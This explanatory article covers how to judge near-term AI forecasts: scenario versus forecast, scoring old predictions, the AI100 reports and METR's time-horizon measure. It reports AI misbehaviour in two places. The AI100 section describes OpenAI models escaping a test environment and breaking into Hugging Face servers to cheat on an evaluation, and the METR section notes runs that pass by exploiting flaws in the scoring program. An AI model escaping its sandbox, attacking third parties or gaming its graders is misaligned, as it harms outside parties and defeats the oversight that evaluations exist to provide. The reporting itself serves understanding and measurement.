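# Which AI-driven changes are plausible within one to five years, and how to tell them from long-range predictions

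## What a one-to-five-year claim about AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to take human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or planning. Short-range AI forecasting means predicting what this software will change in the next one to five years, or between December 2027 and December 2031 when counted from the end of 2026. Long-range predictions concern outcomes ten or more years away, or give no date. Most science fiction about thinking machines is long-range, and so are many expert forecasts.

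People easily confuse near-term claims with long-range predictions because both use the same words. "AI will transform medicine" could be a claim about what hospitals will buy in 2028 or a hope about the century. Researchers also haven't settled how soon some changes could come. Some expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed up the next generation, and so on. Outcomes that people used to place decades away could arrive before 2031 if this loop is strong, but most of them will not if it is weak.

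### Forecast, scenario and projection

Climate scientists have long had to distinguish these three words, and their definitions also work well for AI. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a projection broadly as any description of the future and the path to it, and more narrowly, in climate science, as the output of a model that scientists run forward in time. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is a coherent, plausible description of one possible future, and it need not have a probability attached.

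Suppose some measure of AI performance has doubled every year. Extending that trend to 2029 gives a projection. The projection becomes a forecast when it includes a probability, such as a 70% chance that the 2029 value will fall within a certain range. A scenario is a story about a country in which the trend continued.

In practice, usage is looser than this. The IPCC (2007) noted that some studies use "scenario" for what are really best guesses, and people writing about AI do the same. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is stricter. It describes five scenarios for 2030, calls them "not predictions", and does not assess how likely they are. In one of them, AI pushes people out of most tasks and causes widespread job losses, so a headline saying the British government expects this would be wrong. But the same document also lists forecasts, such as that AI systems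 will likely work more autonomously by 2030, so readers need to check whether a given statement is a forecast or part of a scenario.

### How far ahead is far?

The forecast range is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous forecaster niplav sorts ranges into three bands: short (less than a year), medium (one to ten years) and long (more than ten). The scheme follows Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which defines only the long range, as ten years or more. Claims about 2027 to 2031 fall in the nearer half of the middle band. These bands are only a convention, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the best-known studies of expert prediction, called one to two years short-term and, in most cases, three to five years long-term.

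The accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell at longer range, but less sharply than his description suggests. He has written that it declined toward chance five years out. In the notes that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, published with his post, the experts' stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. These questions were about elections, growth rates and borders, so we can learn only a little about AI from them.

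niplav's results are odder still. Across some 45,000 forecasts on each of two public websites, the correlation between range and error was close to zero. On any single question, forecasts made nearer the end were generally better, as one would expect. Part of the explanation seems to be that the long-running questions drew more accurate forecasts to begin with. A long range, then, is no proof that a forecast is bad. The more common trouble with old long-range forecasts is that nobody can tell whether they came true.

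Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. He also cites a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well only on IQ tests. The 1964 forecast lacked a resolution criterion, an observation, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. The forecasting site Metaculus requires one for every question, and its staff apply it. PredictionBook, an older site, had no such rule and let anybody judge.

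When no measurement fits a claim, a forecaster can name people to judge it. One Metaculus question asked whether certain inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. The same method would work for "AI writes novels as good as the prize-winners", though it would take some effort.

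A forecast also needs to state its confidence as a number. Muehlhauser retells Tetlock's story about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which American military chiefs had given a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he meant odds of three to one against. President Kennedy apparently took them to mean much better odds.

### Four links between a machine and a changed world

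Much confusion about AI comes from treating a test result as if it were already a social change. At least four separate things have to happen between the two.

Capability is what an AI system can do in tests. Reliability on real tasks is whether it still performs well in a workplace, where information may be missing and clients may change their minds. Adoption is how widely and intensively people and firms use it. An aggregate effect is a change large enough to see in economy-wide measures such as employment, productivity or economic growth.

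In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a similar chain, from methods to products, early adoption and then adaptation. He warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on the same argument, adds that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. This is a fair warning about the gap between capability and reliability, but it is too strong as a general rule, since fixing a bug is both easy to score and real work.

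Each link adds delay. In the slowest scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, AI takes "years, not months" to enter complex business processes because firms must customise it, review its security and train their staff. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the reasons are sensible. The delays can overlap, since firms can adopt last year's systems while laboratories build next year's.

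Each link can also fail by itself. In two of the British scenarios for 2030, AI reaches the same level of capability, matching most people at most cognitive tasks. Labour markets adapt and many new roles appear in one, while displacement is widespread in the other. The Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption in its 2026 edition to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. If each of four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the one before it held, the whole chain has only a 41% chance of holding.

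### "AI will replace software engineers"

Nobody could score this claim as it stands, because it has no date and "replace" could mean anything from writing most of the code to eliminating all the jobs. Asking a separate question about each link divides it into four claims.

Capability has moved fastest. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. That length rose from around four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. The Office adds that the measure is specific to such tasks and does not show that models are equally autonomous in other work. The first question below therefore requires longer tasks and a higher success rate. All the thresholds are illustrative, and a forecaster may use others if she picks them before the results come in.

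| Link | Question | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2027, will an AI system complete software tasks that take a skilled engineer 40 hours, at an 80% success rate? | A published result from METR, or from another evaluator the forecaster names beforehand, on tasks that engineers have timed |
| Reliability on real tasks | By 31 December 2028, will firms accept AI's work on ordinary engineering jobs as often as their engineers' work? | A published trial in at least ten firms that assigns real jobs at random to AI or to engineers, with reviewers who do not know which did the work; void if nobody runs one |
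| Adoption | By 31 December 2029, will half of US firms that employ software developers let AI make most routine code changes without a developer writing any of the code? | A representative survey by a national statistical office, with the wording fixed now; vendors' sales figures do not count |
| Aggregate effect | By 31 December 2031, will the number of software developers employed in the United States be 30% below its 2026 level? | The latest official occupational count available on that date, against the count for 2026 |

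Someone could put 85% on the first question and 10% on the last without contradicting themselves. Two people who argue about whether AI will replace engineers may agree on the first three questions and disagree only about whether cheaper software makes firms want more of it.

The last criterion has a weakness, because a count of jobs shows whether employment fell but not whether AI caused it. High interest rates or offshoring could cause the same drop. To establish the cause, the forecaster would also have to specify a comparison in advance, for example with occupations that AI affects less.

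### Near is not the same as modest

The size of a change does not determine how soon it could happen, so a claim about the next one to five years can be sober even if the change it describes is large. According to figures quoted by the Government Office for Science, weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. A new drug for a rare disease might help only a few thousand patients but can still be a decade away because the trials take that long.

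The British scenarios all describe 2030. They range from AI that beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that beats experts at virtually all of them. The office consulted widely and did not rule out the upper end, so sounding like science fiction is a poor reason to reject a claim about 2030.

A short-range claim about AI starts from systems that exist today and specifies what has to happen next, so people can check in a year whether the first step has happened. Many stories about AI start with a finished machine, such as a robot servant or an all-knowing computer, and the author works out what follows. Such a story may be full of insight about people, but it includes no intermediate steps to check and no date by which its predictions should have come true.

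*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known mix of near-term forecast and long-range prediction. In its story, AI exceeds the best people at every cognitive task within about two and a half years, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. This resembles a prediction about a finished machine, but the story starts with the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 and works forward one period at a time. It gives dates and quantities, including a training run using 200 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and because it gives dates, other people have since been able to grade its early parts.

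*AI 2027* should be read only partly as a forecast. A note added later explains that 2027 was the team's modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. If the probability trails off slowly over many later years, 2027 can be the most likely single year while the odds still favour a later date. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, and the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

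Another co-author, Eli Lifland, explained the trade-off in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but adding detail makes a story less likely. They wrote what they thought most likely for the timing, the government's role and whether AI would turn against its makers. They had to pick something for the AI's exact goals, and Lifland recalled giving their pick perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

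He also warned that a story built by always choosing the most likely next event can itself be unlikely. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also differ in how much they shaped the story. Lifland told Filan that the forecasts of computing power were made early and went almost directly into it. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would improve after that, mainly explained the team's reasoning, because changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. A reader can find either the plot or the computing forecasts useful while doubting the other.

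The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040*, a story that has dates but is not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction".

### Six questions to put to any claim

The following questions, based on the distinctions above, help find the weak point in a claim. They are not an established test, and a claim that does badly on one of them may still come true.

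1. Does the claim have a date and a measurable outcome? If nobody can name the observation that would count against it, the other questions have little to work on.
2. Does a measured trend reach it? A trend that must continue for two more years at its present pace is better support than one that must first speed up.
3. Has anyone shown it in a trial or on real work? A high benchmark score is evidence of capability only.
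4. Are people adopting it, and how fast? Hours of use, or the share of a firm's work that AI does, reveal more than the number of accounts.
5. Do the lead times fit? A lead time is the minimum that construction, testing, approval or manufacture takes before anyone can use the thing. A claim about 2029 that needs a power station should allow for building the power station.
6. Does it depend on a feedback loop whose strength is unknown? *AI 2027* does: recursive self-improvement carries the story from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. Anyone who makes such a claim should give two probabilities, one that the loop is strong enough and one for the outcome if it is.

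## How long-range predictions about AI have fared, from science fiction to expert forecasts

Stories about artificial workers are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, a factory makes cheap labourers who eventually rise up and kill nearly everyone. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They also hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. Finally, they hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them.

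Science fiction shows what people want from machines, but it heavily overrepresents dramatic futures, because writers need conflict and a plot and have no reason to choose the most likely future. Software that gradually gets better at processing insurance claims is plausible, for example, but would make a dull film.

Most science fiction is impossible to score as a forecast. Arthur C. Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick put a talking, chess-playing, murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). By 2001, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold a conversation like the one in the film. Anyone scoring the film would have to decide how much each of these abilities counts, because the film-makers never said. A story can also be a warning, and it would be odd to mark the author down if people heeded it and the disaster didn't happen.

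Science fiction writers have also made predictions outside their fiction, which are easier to score. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, collected such predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein and judged which had come true. The results were mixed, with Asimov well ahead of Heinlein. Most of the predictions concerned technology and society in general, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that science fiction writers aren't necessarily poor forecasters.

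### Researchers and futurists who gave dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of the work that people do. The forecast was at least easy to check, because it gave a date and predicted an outcome so broad that nobody disputes the result.

Simon's claim is famous because it failed, so it can't show how accurate predictions about AI are in general. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts disagreed widely with each other, and their predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed.

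A prediction twenty years out is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. But many of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala were mostly measuring how much the predictions disagreed and how closely they resembled past failures. Neither proves that a particular date is wrong. If people predict something "in twenty years" every year and it eventually happens, one of them will have been right about the date, perhaps for no good reason.

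Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was more specific. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained about a hundred predictions for 2019, and volunteers later recruited by Armstrong judged more than half of them false. This is a poor score, although the marking was strict, because something that arrived in 2023 would still count as wrong. That standard is right for anyone who had to plan for 2019, but being four years late on a twenty-year forecast is a small error and matters less when judging whether the idea was absurd.

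To counter overly optimistic forecasts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every January since. Many of them have the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster who chooses distant dates can go years without being wrong. A record like that is weak evidence of skill until the dates get closer, but other people can at least check the predictions.

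In the early 2020s Brooks wrote that he expected things overall to go even more slowly than he had thought in 2018. He had a good case on cars. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so his revision went in the wrong direction for software that writes and converses.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser observed that people cite a few prescient forecasts or a few failures, depending on whether they already think long-range forecasting works. He looked for large collections of forecasts, made at least ten years ahead, that someone had scored systematically, and found only a few. He then commissioned a follow-up to one of the most transparent studies, by the same researchers, focused on long-range forecasts. He found it hard to learn much from either the existing collections or the follow-up.

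Vague wording, as in the 1964 forecast about "high-IQ machines", caused much of the trouble. Another forecast from that year was that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could have meant access for thousands of people or for billions.

Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check without the right data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. AI forecasts could easily run into the same problem. A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score for 2036 assumes that somebody will still run that benchmark.

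Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. If half of someone's predictions come true, she was well calibrated if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90%. Nearly all the AI predictions above came without probabilities, so we can't judge them this way.

A forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only easy things, so Muehlhauser also wanted to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time. Such comparisons were usually unavailable. The forecasters also often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

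### A test over 25 years

One study avoids most of these problems. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 forecasters made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

In both years the forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries, including Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, or through war or negotiation between states. The researchers chose things that change slowly, and they left out countries with no realistic chance, such as Iceland.

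They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most of the events never happen.

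A harder baseline to beat gives every candidate the average rate of change. If 12% of the candidates went nuclear within 25 years, each one gets a 12% chance. This baseline has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the rate.

| Question | Years ahead | Share that changed | Specialists' error | Other forecasters' error | Error from guessing the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
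| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with time, and they grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear status. Part of the growth comes from the questions themselves, because more things had changed after 25 years and the average rate was a worse guide. The comparison with the last column allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was roughly a third below that of the average-rate guess at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. The nuclear specialists did better. Their error was about two-thirds lower at 10 years and still half as large at 25. (These fractions come from rounded scores, so they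 are approximate.)

Expertise therefore helped with one subject and made no significant difference with the other. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the danger because it makes their field look important.

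One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 illustrates what the nuclear specialists knew. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong forces held most of them back, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, in the forecaster's view, and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The border specialists seem to have had no comparable knowledge of which disputes would end in a new border.

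The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A 10% chance in each five-year period comes to 41% over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or above gave later figures that were lower than a constant risk would imply. The risk from AI may not be constant, but a person who gives some AI outcome 10% by 2031 and 15% by 2051 should explain why the risk falls so much after 2031.

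Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study is weak evidence. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had picked questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right. All the nuclear changes occurred in just three countries. A single rare event could also have reversed the result. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack occurred.

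For AI, the study gives the most reason to trust forecasts of things that change slowly and have known causes, such as how long it takes to build power stations. It gives much less reason to trust forecasts of things that can change within a year or two, as some AI capabilities have.

### Sober experts who also missed

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by Peter Stone and colleagues, described what AI might do in a typical North American city. It covered eight areas, including transport, health care, employment and entertainment. The panel dismissed the frightening machines of films and novels as fictional and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

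The third report appeared in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, writes that one of the report's main conclusions is that few people had predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The 2016 panel was writing about 2030, which hasn't arrived, but the two reports can already be roughly compared.

The first panel was too optimistic in expecting self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but most people still drive themselves.

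In 2016 the panel thought AI would replace tasks more than whole jobs in the near term, and this has held up fairly well. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the new panel's evidence. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. But a study by Anthropic, an AI company, found slower hiring of young people without higher unemployment, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours.

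Writing, mathematics and software are among the biggest surprises. The 2026 panel says AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, all of which people had believed to be beyond its reach. The first panel expected better conversation with machines, but a reader of its report would have been more likely to expect a self-driving car by 2026 than a machine that wrote publishable mathematics.

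According to Infobae, the 2026 panel writes that seeing is no longer believing, because anyone can fake a photograph or a voice, and that lethal strikes have already occurred in active conflicts without a human decision. War was not one of the eight areas in the 2016 report, so the first panel can't have been wrong about it, but a city official who relied on that report to learn what AI would change would have missed its use in war.

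**Dangerous behaviour.** The new panel says that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it was testing hacking ability. The incident was far from an uprising, and the 2016 panel's judgement about humanity as a whole still stands. But it fits the description "an AI escapes from its laboratory and attacks a company" reasonably well, and in 2016 that would have sounded like the plot of a film.

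The second AI100 panel, writing in 2021, didn't foresee ChatGPT either, although it came out only a little over a year later. The 2026 panel admits this. The length of the forecast alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a November 2026 talk in which Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the latest panel, discussed why the field's own insiders had underestimated "how far scaling the transformer would go". The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and scaling means giving it more data and computing power.

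Spending may be part of the answer. Infobae, citing the report, says developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021 and training one costs nearly $500 million in 2026. A researcher in 2021 could have understood the method well and still not expected companies to spend a hundred times as much on it.

The 2026 panel now thinks that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, and that progress will depend more on efficient algorithms and on models that reason before they answer. It may be right. It also forecasts more broadly that, if the current pace continues, the next five years will surprise us just as much. That would be very hard to score in 2031, because it isn't clear how much surprise would count.

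### How much "it sounds like science fiction" should count

Simon and Kurzweil expected too much too soon. The AI100 panels underestimated language models, though the first panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Discounting whatever AI enthusiasts say would therefore have worked well in 1965 but badly in 2021.

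Sounding like science fiction is some evidence against a claim. Fiction writers favour drama, and their audiences may find dramatic outcomes easier to imagine than dull ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of false claims about AI in 2031 and 40% of true ones sound like science fiction. Someone who initially gave a claim a 20% chance should lower that to about 14% if it sounds like science fiction. That adjustment is worth making, but she could learn much more by asking whether the claim has a date or whether anyone has measured progress towards it.

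Long-range predictions deserve no extra credit for sounding more moderate than a robot revolt. According to a Pew survey that the 2026 panel cites, 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Nobody has defined a positive effect, so there will be no clear way to judge in 2046 which group was right.

When Simon wrote in 1965, he had no measurements of how fast machines were approaching human abilities, so he had no trend to extend. By the time of the 2021 panel, researchers had published measurements of how language models improved as they grew. The panel's forecasters could have extended those curves, but they would still have had to guess what the improvement would let people do.

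## Measured trends and how far ahead they can be extended

Extending a trend in AI ability requires a scale that fits both weak and strong models, which ordinary benchmarks rarely provide. If a test were hard enough for the models of 2026, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, would fail nearly every question, while the 2026 models would get nearly everything right on a test that suited GPT-2. METR instead measures how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

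### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes each task as self-contained, with clear instructions and an outcome that a program can score. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the easiest tasks take a few seconds, such as answering a factual question about a programming language. One of the hardest is fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes people about 30 hours.

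METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would be two and a half, so one slow person distorts the result less. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

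Next, the model tries each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Some runs succeed by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without solving the problem. METR searches for these runs with keywords, with language models and by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores. The more often a model cheats, the more its result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

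Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written like this:

P = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^k)

P is the model's chance of success, L is how long the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. Setting P = 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of H × (1/4)^(1/k).

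The 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58, which makes the curve quite flat. On this curve, the model would complete about 96% of one-minute tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

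Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard and doesn't show that a model is reliable. He is right about reliability, but how much it matters depends on the work. A model that succeeds half the time may save a programmer a lot of effort, because she can run the code, see that it fails and try again, but it would be no use to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

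The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, although people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. The models METR tests usually finish several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may need much less than two hours to do a two-hour task. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every such task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

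### From two seconds to a working week

The table gives the series to date, with most figures taken from Lee. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a lower bound because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information on METR's latest update. That update used a different set of tasks.

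| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The time horizon grew 5,400-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-5, which is about twelve doublings in six and a half years, or one about every six months. Over the next six months it grew from three hours to twelve, a doubling every three months.

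The second figure is much less certain than the first, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling took about eight months if the true value was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

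A strong model solves most of the hard tasks, so few are left to show where its ability ends. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and have widened as the tasks ran out. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The series can therefore show a trend over several years, but it reveals little about changes over a few months.

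In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) said that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the others would take. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt one.

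### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also includes the statement that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, the time horizon is still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

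Both tasks are hard to measure and to train for because success is hard to check. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

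The result on designing tests is a reason not to extend the software trend to all research. But a score of zero gives little indication of how much the models still have to improve. If the first useful design arrives in 2027, it may look like a leap even if the designs had been improving all along.

### Are the human times any good?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his main complaints is about the people METR timed. The original study had only around three successful attempts per task, by people mostly from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly.

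The sample was small. The objection about pay is weaker, because METR also paid bonuses for finishing successfully and for beating everyone else's time. METR itself says the times are probably too long, but for a different reason. Its testers are unfamiliar with each project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

Errors like these mostly affect the level of the time horizon, not its growth rate. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's time horizon halves, so 12 hours becomes six, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large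 as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

An error changes the measured growth rate only if it differs between short tasks and long ones. ErnestScribbler describes one such possible error, which can't be checked with the available data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for a typical programmer, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

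Witkin also estimates that around a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, have public solutions online. Models may have seen these solutions in training, which would inflate their scores. The trend would be inflated too if newer models have memorised more of the solutions than older ones.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

The more serious objection, which METR itself acknowledges, is that its tasks are tidier than real work. A program must be able to score each task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The model doesn't have to deal with other people, a single mistake rarely ruins the task, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it.

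METR tried to measure the difference by giving each task a messiness score out of 16. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin notes that none of the models in the original study, which are now old, succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks METR should have made this its main result.

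METR replies that messy tasks lower performance without obviously changing the trend. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also accepts that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Second Thoughts doubts that growth rates will match across fields. Transistors and wind turbines, for example, both get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them, but the price of transistors falls much faster.

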